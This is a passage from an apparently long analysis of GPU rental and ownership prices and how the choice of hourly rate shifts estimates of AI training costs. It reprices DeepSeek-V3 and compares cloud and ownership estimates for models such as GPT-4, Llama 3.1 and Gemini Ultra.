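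Microsoft pays 20% of the price of each batch in advance and gets the money back as credit after the 24th month. If the credit is spread evenly over the last three years, 10% interest on the advance would raise the effective price by about 7%. Microsoft can borrow at a lower rate than that, so the advance costs Microsoft less than it is worth to IREN.

| Contract | Chips | Term | Rate per GPU-hour |
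|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection, Osaka, July 2025 | 5,000 B200s | 3 years | $3.09 |
| Datasection, Sydney, October 2025 | 10,000 B200s (assumed) | 3 years | $3.04 |
| Datasection, Sydney, December 2025 | 10,000 B300s | 3 years | $3.39, or $3.67 with setup |
| IREN and Microsoft, November 2025 | 77,000–96,000 GB300s (estimated) | 5 years | $2.31–2.88 |

Microsoft committed for two years longer than Tencent and rented several times as many chips, both of which normally lower the price. Microsoft's lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that Tencent paid extra for being Chinese.

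### Contracts that disclose too little

ByteDance's largest known foreign lease is in Malaysia. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the company was working with a local cloud operator, Aolani, to deploy about 36,000 B200s, with hardware costing more than $2.5 billion. Neither company has published the rent.

The hardware costs about $69,400 per chip. Repaying that over five years at 10% interest would take $2.09 an hour, and power, building and staff at American prices would bring the total to about $2.63. This ownership cost assumes constant use, and the rent could be quite different. Tom's Hardware points out that Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware before the deal and that it is unclear who is paying for the expansion. If ByteDance is financing the servers, it might pay a low rent that leaves out most of their cost.

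Chinese companies have announced even larger contracts at home. Yicai Global's *China's Sharetronic Data Secures USD5.6 Billion AI Computing Cloud Service Contract* reports a five-year order starting in October 2026 and worth up to 37.5 billion yuan. Sharetronic withheld the client's name and the details of the service, citing business confidentiality, so any estimate of the number of servers depends entirely on the assumed rent. The order would cover about 5,200 servers at 120,000 yuan a month each, the reported price of a large three-year H200 lease, but only about 3,300 at 190,000 yuan, the highest B300 rent reported in April.

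Hec Tech, a materials manufacturer that entered the computing business in 2025, signed three five-year contracts between May and July 2026. According to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal*, the latest is worth 13 to 15 billion yuan, and the client will pay a monthly fee for each server that passes its acceptance test. An analyst would want to know that fee, but the company announced neither the fee nor the number of servers. The contract's total value is also only an estimate, with the high end about 15% above the low end.

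### Renewals at twice the original price

A contract price can become outdated long before the chips do. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November results call, says the company reported multi-year renewals of Hopper contracts at twice the original price. It also says B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch.

Renewal prices cannot typically have doubled for contracts signed during the 2023 shortage. One-year H100 contracts cost about $3 an hour then, and twice that would be $6, well above even the median on-demand list price of $3.92 in November 2026. Customers who signed at about $1.70 in October 2025, near the bottom of the market, could plausibly have renewed at $3.40. Nvidia has a reason to choose striking examples, because customers and lenders will pay more for chips that seem to hold their value.

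A company that renewed its contract in November may therefore pay twice as much for the same H100 as one whose cheap contract still has a year left. The date a developer signed its contract can affect a training-cost estimate more than the date it trained the model.

### What a Chinese developer pays abroad

MEXC cites people familiar with the work who say that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all train models outside China. A foreign supplier buys its servers at the normal price and can rent them to customers from other countries, so a Chinese developer has to offer roughly what those customers would pay. Chinese rents and grey-market server prices therefore do not give the cost of training abroad.

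The Sydney contract fits this. Its rent of $3.67 is above the estimate for Microsoft's much larger lease but below the $4.03 average for private B300 deals in April 2026. It is also 18% below the $4.46 it would have cost to own a B300 server bought in China for 4 million yuan in late 2025. Leasing abroad must have become more advantageous as Chinese server prices rose, at least for customers who had already fixed their rent.

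Public prices for the region are still a weak guide to such leases. SMM's new Southeast Asian series covers advertised prices for chips such as the H100 and H200 in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, but excludes customised deals. Developers rarely disclose where they trained a model, and an analyst who does not know the country should calculate the cost at both foreign and Chinese rates.

### New limits on foreign leases

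The Financial Times reported in early November 2026 that Nvidia requires cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The requirement applies only to new contracts. Nvidia gave it verbally, according to Stan, and neither confirmed nor denied it to the press. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) adds that Nvidia had been telling customers about the requirement for several months, that it applies worldwide and that Nvidia's sales teams enforce it.

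Under this requirement, a company that wants to rent 10,000 chips to Tencent has to rent about 10,400 similar ones to customers from elsewhere. In a shortage it can find those customers easily, so the effect on Tencent's price should be small. In a glut it might have to cut its price to attract them. If it gave them a discount of $0.40 an hour, it would have to charge Tencent about $0.42 more to earn the same overall.

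The effect also depends on how Nvidia measures the 51%, which reports describe inconsistently. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, refers to a share of revenue. If that is right, charging Chinese customers more means they reach their limit with fewer chips. At $5 an hour for Chinese customers and $4 for others, Chinese customers could rent at most 43% of the chips.

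Government restrictions are likely to matter more. American export rules long left foreign leasing largely unrestricted, as TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* explains. In May 2025, shortly before Datasection completed the Osaka deal, the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era plan to close this gap. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now closes much of it.

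The rule's limit of about 760 H100s is too low for most large training runs. On that many chips, training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about five months instead of two. The Osaka lease covers chips more than twice as fast as the H100 and would be at least 13 times the limit.

If the United States refuses most licences, large Chinese developers will have to compete for the few foreign data centres with a licence, or train at home at Chinese prices. Foreign contract rates from 2025 would then be a poor guide to the cost of Chinese models trained in 2027. Chinese customers already bear much of this risk, because Datasection can cancel their contracts if the rules tighten. Datasection's chief executive told reporters that replacing a customer might stop operations for a week.

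## Training-cost estimates across many models

If all the hourly rates used are double the true rates, every cost estimate doubles, but the estimated annual growth rate stays the same. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier and colleagues, is the main study of both the level and the growth of training costs. It estimates the cost of the largest training runs in two ways, from the cost of owning the hardware and from cloud rental prices.

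### How the study priced 41 models

Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable AI models. They kept the 276 that were published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of the computation used. The 41 "frontier" models are those that ranked among the ten largest by computation when they came out. The price data consist of 142 records for 24 kinds of chip, with 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices.

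The ownership method uses the purchase prices and the depreciation formula, plus electricity. For the cloud method, Cottier and colleagues had to match each model with a rent:

1. They looked up rents for the chip that the developer used.
2. They kept those from the cloud company that the developer most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's own laboratories and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI.
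3. They estimated when the developer obtained the chips by taking the publication date and subtracting the training time and another two months for preparation. If the training time was unknown, they used the median of about 33 days.
4. They chose the price closest to that date, by default the one for a three-year commitment.
5. If no price fitted, they used a substitute, such as the rent for a similar chip.

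They chose three-year rental prices because a few cloud companies had quoted them prices well below their public list prices. The three-year price seemed closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter rental.

The data contain 90 rental prices for 24 chips, an average of fewer than four per chip over about eight years. Cottier and colleagues found that the exact date made little difference, because the recorded prices were sparse and stable. Contract prices are less stable, and a method based on hyperscalers' list prices would have missed most of the fall in H100 contract prices up to October 2025.

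### How fast costs have grown

| Cost measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cost with electricity | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4–3.7 |
| Cloud rent | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 |
| Price of buying all the hardware | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 |

At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, costs double roughly every nine months and rise about 1,100-fold in eight years. Cost estimates from the cloud method are about twice as high on average, but their growth rate is not significantly different.

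The trend accounts for only 58% of the variation in ownership costs, measured on a logarithmic scale, so it describes the group much better than it describes any single model.

Leaving out Google's chips raises the growth rate significantly, to 2.9 in the paper's text and 3.0 in its table. Google's models probably flatten the trend because some were expensive early on and others were cheap later. Epoch AI's current list of ownership costs puts AlphaGo Zero at $600,000 in 2017 and PaLM 2 at $5 million in 2023, an eighth of the cost of GPT-4.

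The main result also stayed the same when the researchers revised their work. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the first version, covered 45 models, compared with 41 in the revision. There, ownership cost already grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and cloud cost by a factor of 2.6.

#### The sensitivity tests

Appendix B of the paper tests the assumptions behind the ownership method. The main estimate uses a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year.

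| Change in the method | Average effect on costs | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of 0.10 | −15% | Not significant |
| Depreciation of 0.18 | +10% | Not significant |
| Depreciation of 0.30 | +30% | Not significant |
| Longer gap between buying chips and training | −4% | None |
| Shorter gap | +10% | None |
| Top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 | | Similar growth |
| Models chosen by distance above the computation trend | | Slower growth |

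The 0.30 rate is an extreme case, based on a claim that a single chip had become 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. The last test gives slower growth because it leaves out many early models, which were cheap to train.

These tests all use the same price records. Cottier and colleagues accounted for possible price errors separately, by simulating the uncertainty in each input. For a model trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for the ownership cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or from $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The number of chip-hours, which they considered accurate within a factor of three, contributes more to this range than the price of a GPU, which they considered accurate within a factor of two.

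### Why a wrong rate can still give the right growth

The growth rate is the slope of a line through the logarithms of the costs, and

log(cost) = log(GPU-hours) + log(hourly rate)

If every rate is double its true value, every point on the log scale moves up by log 2. The fitted line moves up by the same amount, and its slope does not change.

The slope changes if the error grows or shrinks over time. If the assumed rates are 1.5 times too high at the start of the period and 3 times too high at the end, the error has doubled, and the effect on the slope depends on how long that took. Over eight years, the doubling adds about 9% to the growth factor each year, so true growth of 2.4 times a year would be estimated as 2.6. Over two years, it adds 41% a year, and the same true growth would be estimated as 3.4. A changing error therefore distorts the trend in a long study much less than it distorts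 a comparison between two recent models.

Such errors are likely in practice. List prices stayed high in 2024 and 2025 while contract prices fell, so estimates based on list prices were too high by a growing margin. The error would also change if developers gradually moved from renting chips to owning them while an analyst kept using rental prices.

### The same models at two prices

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field (the "AI Index"), bases its training-cost estimates on cloud rents. The table compares them with Epoch AI's ownership costs, and both sets are adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI also supplied the AI Index's estimates, so the two sets differ in method but are not independent measurements.

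| Model | Published | Chips | Ownership cost | Cloud-rent cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Nvidia | $2 million | $4 million | 2.0 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | $3 million | $12 million | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Nvidia | $40 million | $79 million | 2.0 |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Google | $5 million | $29 million | 5.8 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | Nvidia | $10 million | $26 million | 2.6 |
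| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Google | $30 million | $192 million | 6.4 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Nvidia | $10 million | $41 million | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Nvidia | $50 million | $170 million | 3.4 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Nvidia | $30 million | $107 million | 3.6 |

Epoch AI rounds most of its figures to one digit, so the ratios of cloud-rent cost to ownership cost are rough. Still, for models trained on Nvidia chips, the ratio seems to have risen from 2.0–2.6 through 2023 to 3.4–4.1 in 2024. Such a change distorts estimates of cost growth over short periods. Between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, for example, the ownership cost rose by 25% and the cloud-rent cost by 115%.

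Developers have published enough information to check the two methods on only two models, and the results conflict. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used 1.16 million A100-hours. The project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $2 million from cloud rents and $0.8 million to $0.9 million from ownership, so the ownership method came closer.

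For OPT-175B, Meta's training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was 25% below that, and the ownership estimate of $0.7 million was 65% below. The log's hourly figure is approximate. If it was a rental price, the cloud method should come closer, because it estimates the cost of renting chips and the ownership method estimates the cost of owning them.

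#### GPT-4

OpenAI did not publish which chips it used to train GPT-4 or how many hours they ran, but analysts generally believe they were A100s. Cottier and colleagues price an A100 at $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 with its share of the server and network. Their estimate of $800 million to buy GPT-4's training hardware therefore implies about 26,000 chips.

The $40 million estimate can be checked the same way. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% utilisation, that is about 53 million A100-hours, or 85 days on 26,000 chips. By the depreciation formula, each chip, with its share of the other equipment, was worth about $17,100 when training started in 2022 and would have lost $0.63 an hour. The total is $34 million before electricity, which is close to the published figure, although the utilisation is a guess.

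With the same number of hours, the AI Index's $79 million implies about $1.48 per A100-hour, compared with $0.75 for ownership.

Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. His figure may be consistent with the lower estimates if it covers more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development costs in their four detailed cases, which would put GPT-4's total, including staff and energy, at roughly $140 million to $190 million.

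#### Gemini Ultra and Google's own chips

The gap is widest for Gemini Ultra, at $30 million based on ownership and $192 million based on rental. (The 2024 edition of the AI Index lists $191 million for the rental figure.) Google trained the model on its own tensor processing units (TPUs), which it rents out but does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a purchase price for the ownership formula.

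The low estimate for a TPU is the manufacturing cost of an H100, scaled to the TPU's speed and date. The high estimate is what Nvidia would have charged for a GPU of the same speed. For the TPU v4, the version used for Gemini Ultra, the two estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, and the training-cost calculation used their geometric mean, $5,176.

If the whole $30 million changed in proportion to the chip price, Gemini Ultra would cost $13 million to train at the low price and $70 million at the high one. The cost at cloud rental prices would still be 2.7 times the higher figure, which is close to the usual gap between renting and owning for models trained on Nvidia chips. Google's chips therefore account for the remaining factor of about 2.3 in the difference.

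The low figure leaves out what Google spent on designing the chip. The high one includes Nvidia's profit margin, which Google did not have to pay. Google's actual spending was probably between the two. Another company could not have bought TPUs at any of these prices, so the rental figure is more relevant to an outsider who wanted to repeat the run on the same chips.

#### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 is the best case for working out the assumed rate, because the developer published the hours. Meta (2024) reports 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the two estimates imply these rates:

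- $170 million ÷ 30.84 million = $5.51 per GPU-hour (cloud rent)
- $50 million ÷ 30.84 million = $1.62 per GPU-hour (ownership)

The number of chip-hours looks right. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which over that many chip-hours implies a utilisation of 35%, the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Stanford HAI says the training lasted about 90 days, which would require about 14,300 chips running constantly.

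The $5.51 rate fits the study's rule of using a three-year price from a hyperscaler. Microsoft's list price was $12.29, and its three-year discounts of 45% to 56% would lower that to between $5.41 and $6.76. But one-year contracts in SemiAnalysis's survey cost $2.20 to $2.50 in the second quarter of 2024. At those prices, the same hours would have cost $68 million to $77 million, less than half the AI Index's figure and about 1.4 to 1.5 times the ownership cost.

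The ownership rate of $1.62 an hour is also plausible. By the depreciation formula, it corresponds to hardware worth about $44,000 per chip at the start of training, or slightly less after subtracting electricity costs from the rate. That is a reasonable value for an H100 with its share of the server and network.

For Llama 3.1, a large part of the gap between the cloud and ownership estimates therefore comes from using a hyperscaler's list prices, even with the three-year discount, rather than from the extra cost of renting.

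### Estimates since 2025

The highest figure on Epoch AI's list is $500 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In its detailed estimate, Epoch AI assumes that training took 246 million H100-hours. It gets $490 million both by pricing those hours at a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 each and by adding the hardware's loss in value to the cost of electricity.

The two methods agree here because Epoch AI assumed a rent close to the $1.80 to $2.10 an hour that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year contracts in the second quarter of 2025, rather than a hyperscaler's list price. At the $5.51 an hour implied for Llama 3.1, the same hours would cost $1.36 billion.

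The agreement supports the hourly rate but not the number of chip-hours, because both calculations use the same number. Epoch AI based that number largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. The number also fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Completing that many operations in those chip-hours would require 57% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, far above the 35% for Llama 3.1. Using 8-bit numbers for much of the work could explain the difference. If xAI used 16-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, the run took about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million.

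Few newer estimates exist, because the largest developers have stopped publishing the necessary details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Its research and development chapter has a heading for the energy used in training but none for the cost.

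Epoch AI now publishes two growth rates for training costs. Its list of ownership costs still gives 2.4 times a year for leading models of all kinds since 2016. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 3.5 times a year, probably for large language models since 2020, like the growth in computation shown beside it.

The faster rate is consistent with Epoch AI's other trends. Computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year.

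If training costs are assumed to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 2.4, the projected cost three years ahead is 3.1 times as high. That difference is larger than the one between the rental and ownership estimates for GPT-4.

### Have billion-dollar training runs arrived?

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplied it by 2.4 a year. Using 2.0 and 2.9, the ends of their interval for the growth rate, gives about $560 million and $2.3 billion for the same date.

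The date when costs pass $1 billion also depends on how an analyst measures them, even if the growth rates are almost identical.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Growth per year | Trend passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | $800 million | 2.5 times | June 2023 |
| Cloud rent | $79 million | 2.5 times | December 2025 |
| Ownership cost | $40 million | 2.4 times | November 2026 |

A constant error in the rate therefore shifts the date in a forecast of this kind. Doubling the rate brings the date forward by about nine months but leaves the growth unchanged.

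Public estimates of training cost based on chip ownership have not yet reached $1 billion. Grok 4's cost was above the trend from GPT-4, which gives only about $305 million for July 2025. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, when it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's. The trend had reached about $720 million by then. The record may have fallen below the trend only because the database is limited to models with enough public information to estimate their cost, which the newest models lack.

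Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and in July that runs costing about that much were already under way. He named no model and did not say how to count the cost. Denain and Wu cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its 2024 research computing budget on the final training runs of all its released models combined.

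Developers have enough chips for a billion-dollar run. At Grok 4's rate of $1.99 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 500 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which could supply that many hours in two weeks. Those two weeks would actually cost less than $1 billion because newer chips do the same work for less money, but a run of two or three months would still probably cost well over $1 billion.

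Company spending also makes a billion-dollar run likely. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of that $10 billion went to research and development, which is a guess, and a tenth of the research and development money went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would be spending about $2 billion a year on final runs. Whether any single run cost $1 billion would depend on how many models that money covered.

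Some people in the industry give much higher figures. 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* reports that Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment company Cisco, put the cost of training a leading model at $3 billion to $5 billion. Patel gave no breakdown, and if his figure includes experiments, staff or chip purchases, it is a poor comparison with the $1 billion forecast.

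## Repricing one training run

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. If those hours stay fixed, the run would cost $2.8 million at $1.00 an hour and $30.8 million at Google's list price. The rates below are for the H100 or the H800, and the mainland Chinese market rents exclude VAT.

| Rate per GPU-hour | Place, date and type of rate | Cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Illustration: loss of value on an owned chip worth $27,000 with its server and network | $2.8 million |
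| $1.17 | Hyperscaler's cost of owning an H100, July 2026 | $3.3 million |
| $1.41 | Cost of owning an H800 in China, autumn 2024: loss of value and electricity | $3.9 million |
| $1.70 | Outside China, October 2025, one-year H100 contract | $4.7 million |
| $1.96 | Cost of owning an H800 in China, autumn 2024, with finance, building and staff | $5.5 million |
| $2.00 | DeepSeek's assumed H800 rent, December 2024 | $5.6 million |
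| $2.17 | Mainland China, November 2026, composite index for leases of a month or more | $6.0 million |
| $2.19 | Mainland China, December 2024, H800 rent estimated from H100 rents | $6.1 million |
| $2.74 | Outside China, October 2026, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds | $7.6 million |
| $3.82 | Ant Group's "fair cost" for an H800-class chip, March 2025 | $10.6 million |
| $4.50 | Nebius, October 2026, on-demand H100 list price | $12.5 million |
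| $7.12 | Hong Kong, 2024, H800 list price in a subsidy scheme | $19.9 million |
| $11.06 | Google, United States, January 2026, on-demand H100 list price | $30.8 million |

The composite index is SMM's, at the level Yicai reported for 20 November. Google's price comes from Holori's online cloud-price calculator, where the page *a3-highgpu-8g* (2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour.

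No mainland Chinese rental price for the H800 is public for late 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3. The best substitute is the estimate of $2.19 per GPU-hour from Chinese H100 rental prices, with a range of $1.71 to $2.67. Across that range, renting the same hours in China would have cost $4.8 million to $7.4 million.

### What the hours cost an owner

DeepSeek used its own cluster, so its real cost per hour depends on what it paid for the chips. Suppose it bought them in 2023 at about $25,000 each, a year before the run. With the server and network, each chip then cost about $50,400, and by the depreciation formula of Cottier and colleagues it was worth about $36,500 when training started. The rest follows in three steps:

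1. The chip loses $36,500 ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10 = $1.34 an hour.
2. Electricity at Chinese industrial prices adds about 6 cents, for a total of $1.41 before rounding.
3. Finance at 10% a year adds 42 cents, and the building and staff about 14 cents, which brings the total to $1.96.

That is very close to the assumed $2, but partly by luck. The total falls to $1.70 if the server costs 1.4 times as much as its chips instead of 1.64 times, and rises to $2.44 if DeepSeek kept the chips busy only 80% of the time.

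SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · 每美元性能*, a page comparing the cost of running one model on different chips, uses a lower ownership cost of $1.17 for an H100 at a hyperscaler in July 2026. A company of that size probably buys and borrows more cheaply than DeepSeek could, so the figure is better as a lower limit for V3 than as an estimate.

### Three errors in choosing a rate

An analyst can use a rate from the wrong date or the wrong market, or use a rental price when the developer owned its chips. These errors differ a lot in size.

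#### Wrong date

V3 came out in late December 2024. Cottier and colleagues' method would use the price from about the start of September. One-year H100 contracts outside China cost around $2.35 per GPU-hour in the second quarter of 2024 and $2.00 in the fourth, so V3's estimated cost varies by about $1 million depending on when the developer agreed its price.

Prices from more distant dates produce larger errors in the estimate. The run costs an estimated $5.6 million at the fourth-quarter price. With the same type of contract, the estimate is $8.3 million at the price in the second half of 2023 (49% more), $4.7 million at the October 2025 price (15% less) and $6.7 million at the April 2026 price (20% more).

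Chinese rents moved further. Training V3 would cost about $8.9 million before VAT at the middle of the 2024 range that Huxiu reports for H100 servers, and $3.3 million at the October 2025 low. An analyst with only one Chinese quote, from the wrong year, could misestimate the cost by more than a factor of two.

A cost estimate based on short-term prices can be off by a sizeable amount within weeks. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, which would raise the estimate for V3 from $7.5 million to $9.1 million. But the transaction index that EconoTimes cites was $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% from about $2.62 a month earlier. Either the September peak was brief or the two figures come from different sets of deals.

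#### Wrong market

Even when the rental price comes from the right date, the type of seller and contract can nearly double the estimated cost. In the fourth quarter of 2024, V3's GPU hours would have cost $5.6 million on a one-year contract and $8.4 million on demand. At the price in SemiAnalysis's composite index, which gives hyperscalers extra weight, they would have cost $10.9 million.

One company's prices can produce both a low and a high estimate. GMI Cloud's *Enterprise‑Ready* (2025), a neocloud's guide to its own prices, lists H100s from $2.50 an hour in a private cloud and from $4.39 on demand. Training V3 would cost $7.0 million at the first price and $12.2 million at the second.

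Prices vary even more between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports H100 prices from $1.38 to $12.29 per GPU-hour in July, which would put the cost of V3's training run between $3.8 million and $34.3 million.

Estimates that start from a hyperscaler's list price can also go wrong by applying the wrong discount. Google's three-year commitment lowers its price from $11.06 to $4.86, according to IntuitionLabs' October price guide, but Holori's calculator shows a saving of only 6%, to $10.40, for the same product and commitment. Holori may be applying the discount to the machine's ordinary processors and memory but not to its GPUs. An analyst who used Holori's figure would price V3 at $29.0 million instead of $13.5 million.

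The country matters less than any of these factors. Chinese H100 rents were 11% to 30% below foreign ones in late 2025 and 2026, depending on the date and whether the quotes included VAT.

#### Wrong concept

Pricing V3 at a rent of $2.00 overstates its cost by 42% if the developer owned its chips and ownership costs include only loss of value and electricity, as they do for Cottier and colleagues. Contract prices for Llama 3.1 similarly gave 1.4 to 1.5 times the ownership cost. But adding finance, the building and staff to the ownership cost shrinks the difference for V3 to 2%. People who disagree about the size of this error may therefore be counting different ownership costs.

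#### All three together

Suppose an analyst in October 2026 prices V3 at Google's list price and presents the result as DeepSeek's spending. The estimate is $30.8 million, nearly eight times the narrow ownership cost of $3.9 million. The excess breaks down as follows:

| Error | Rates compared | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | $2.00 rent and $1.41 ownership cost | 1.42 |
| Date | $2.74 in October 2026 and $2.00 in late 2024 | 1.37 |
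| Market | $11.06 list price and $2.74 for completed rentals | 4.04 |
| Total | $11.06 and $1.41 | 7.8 |

The date factor is approximate because $2.74 is an average of completed rentals, while $2.00 is a one-year contract price. Even so, the choice of market accounts for about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Estimators should therefore check whether a price is a list price before refining the date or the depreciation rate.

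### The rate compared with other uncertainties

When a developer publishes the chip-hours it used, nearly all the uncertainty about the cost of the final run comes from the hourly rate per chip. The computing cost of the whole project also includes experiments and failed runs. To account for these, Cottier and colleagues multiply the cost of the final run by a factor with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4.

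That range comes from quite different cases. For GPT-3, adding only the smaller versions to the main run gives a factor of 1.14. The developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the largest run. For BLOOM, about 63% of the computing went to smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7.

To compare the two uncertainties, treat each as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so

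standard deviation of the log = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

This section uses a 90% interval of $1.70 to $4.50 for the rental rate. The low end is the price of a one-year contract at the bottom of the market, and the high end is a neocloud's on-demand list price.

- Rate: ln(4.50 ÷ 1.70) ÷ 3.29 = 0.296, and squaring this gives a variance of 0.088.
- Rest of development: ln(4 ÷ 1.2) ÷ 3.29 = 0.366, with a variance of 0.134.

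If the two quantities are independent, the variances add, and the rate accounts for 0.088 ÷ (0.088 + 0.134), or about 40%, of the variance in the logarithm of the cost. The experiments account for the other 60%.

For V3, the central estimate for all the computing is 2.788 million GPU-hours × $2.77 per GPU-hour × 2.19, or $16.9 million. The $2.77 and the 2.19 are the midpoints of their intervals on a logarithmic scale. The 90% interval for the total runs from $7.8 million to $37 million, a factor of 2.2 in either direction. Knowing the exact hourly rate would reduce that factor only to 1.8.

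The 40% depends on the ranges, and the range for the rate is a judgement. Changing one range at a time gives these results:

| Ranges used | Share of variance from the rate |
|---|---|
| Rate $1.70–4.50, development factor 1.2–4 | 40% |
| Rate $1.71–2.67, for an analyst who knows the country and the date | 12% |
| Rate $1.70–11.06, for one who might be using a hyperscaler's list price | 71% |
| Development factor 1.2–10, to allow for the ratios in company accounts | 17% |

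Summing the variances also assumes that the two uncertainties are independent. A developer may run fewer experiments when rents are high, and the uncertainties would then partly offset each other, making the total cost less uncertain than the sum implies.

#### When the developer publishes no hours

Many developers disclose less than DeepSeek did for V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, but no training time. If the run lasted between one and three months, it used 1.5 million to 4.4 million GPU-hours. That is about a threefold range, wider than the one between $1.70 and $4.50 per GPU-hour.

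If the number of parameters and tokens is public, an analyst can calculate the operations and has to guess only the utilisation. Denain and Wu considered 15% to 35% likely for the Chinese companies they studied. If nothing is public, Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hours accurate within a factor of three. Treating both as 90% log-normal intervals and keeping the original ranges for the other two quantities gives:

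| What is public | Rate | Hours | Rest of development | Range around the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 40% | 0% | 60% | Factor of 2.2 |
| Parameters and tokens | 30% | 23% | 47% | Factor of 2.4 |
| Neither | 13% | 67% | 20% | Factor of 3.8 |

For a secretive developer, better price data would therefore improve the estimate very little. The rate matters most for models like V3, whose hours are known.

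### Fewer hours or a lower rate?

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, calls V3's $5.6 million "significantly more cost-efficient" than GPT-4's estimated $50 million to $100 million. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) goes further and puts V3 at one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Testing such a claim means splitting it in two:

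ratio of costs = ratio of GPU-hours × ratio of hourly rates

Llama 3.1 405B is the cleanest comparison with DeepSeek's V3, because Meta published its GPU hours and the H100 matches the H800's computing speed. Stanford HAI's estimate of $170 million for Llama is 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3. Llama used 11 times as many GPU hours, and the price per hour was 2.75 times as high, at $5.51 instead of $2. The runs really did differ in hours, but the price gap comes from using a hyperscaler's price for Llama and something close to a contract price for V3, so it isn't evidence that computing was cheaper in China.

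GPT-4 was trained on older chips than V3, so their GPU-hours are not directly comparable. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. On H800s at V3's utilisation, that would take about 17 million GPU-hours and cost $34 million at $2 an hour, six times as much as V3. Older hardware and a higher price per hour can explain the rest of the gap in *LLMs4All*. A developer in any country would have benefited from the newer chips.

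The claim that V3 cost one fiftieth as much as a comparable American model is harder to defend. It implies that the American model cost about $280 million, which would buy 139 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour, 4.5 times as many as Llama used. At Google's list price, the same sum would buy only 25 million GPU-hours. A ratio of 50 is therefore easy to reach by pricing the American model at a hyperscaler's list rate, or by counting its whole development, while counting only V3's final run at $2 an hour.

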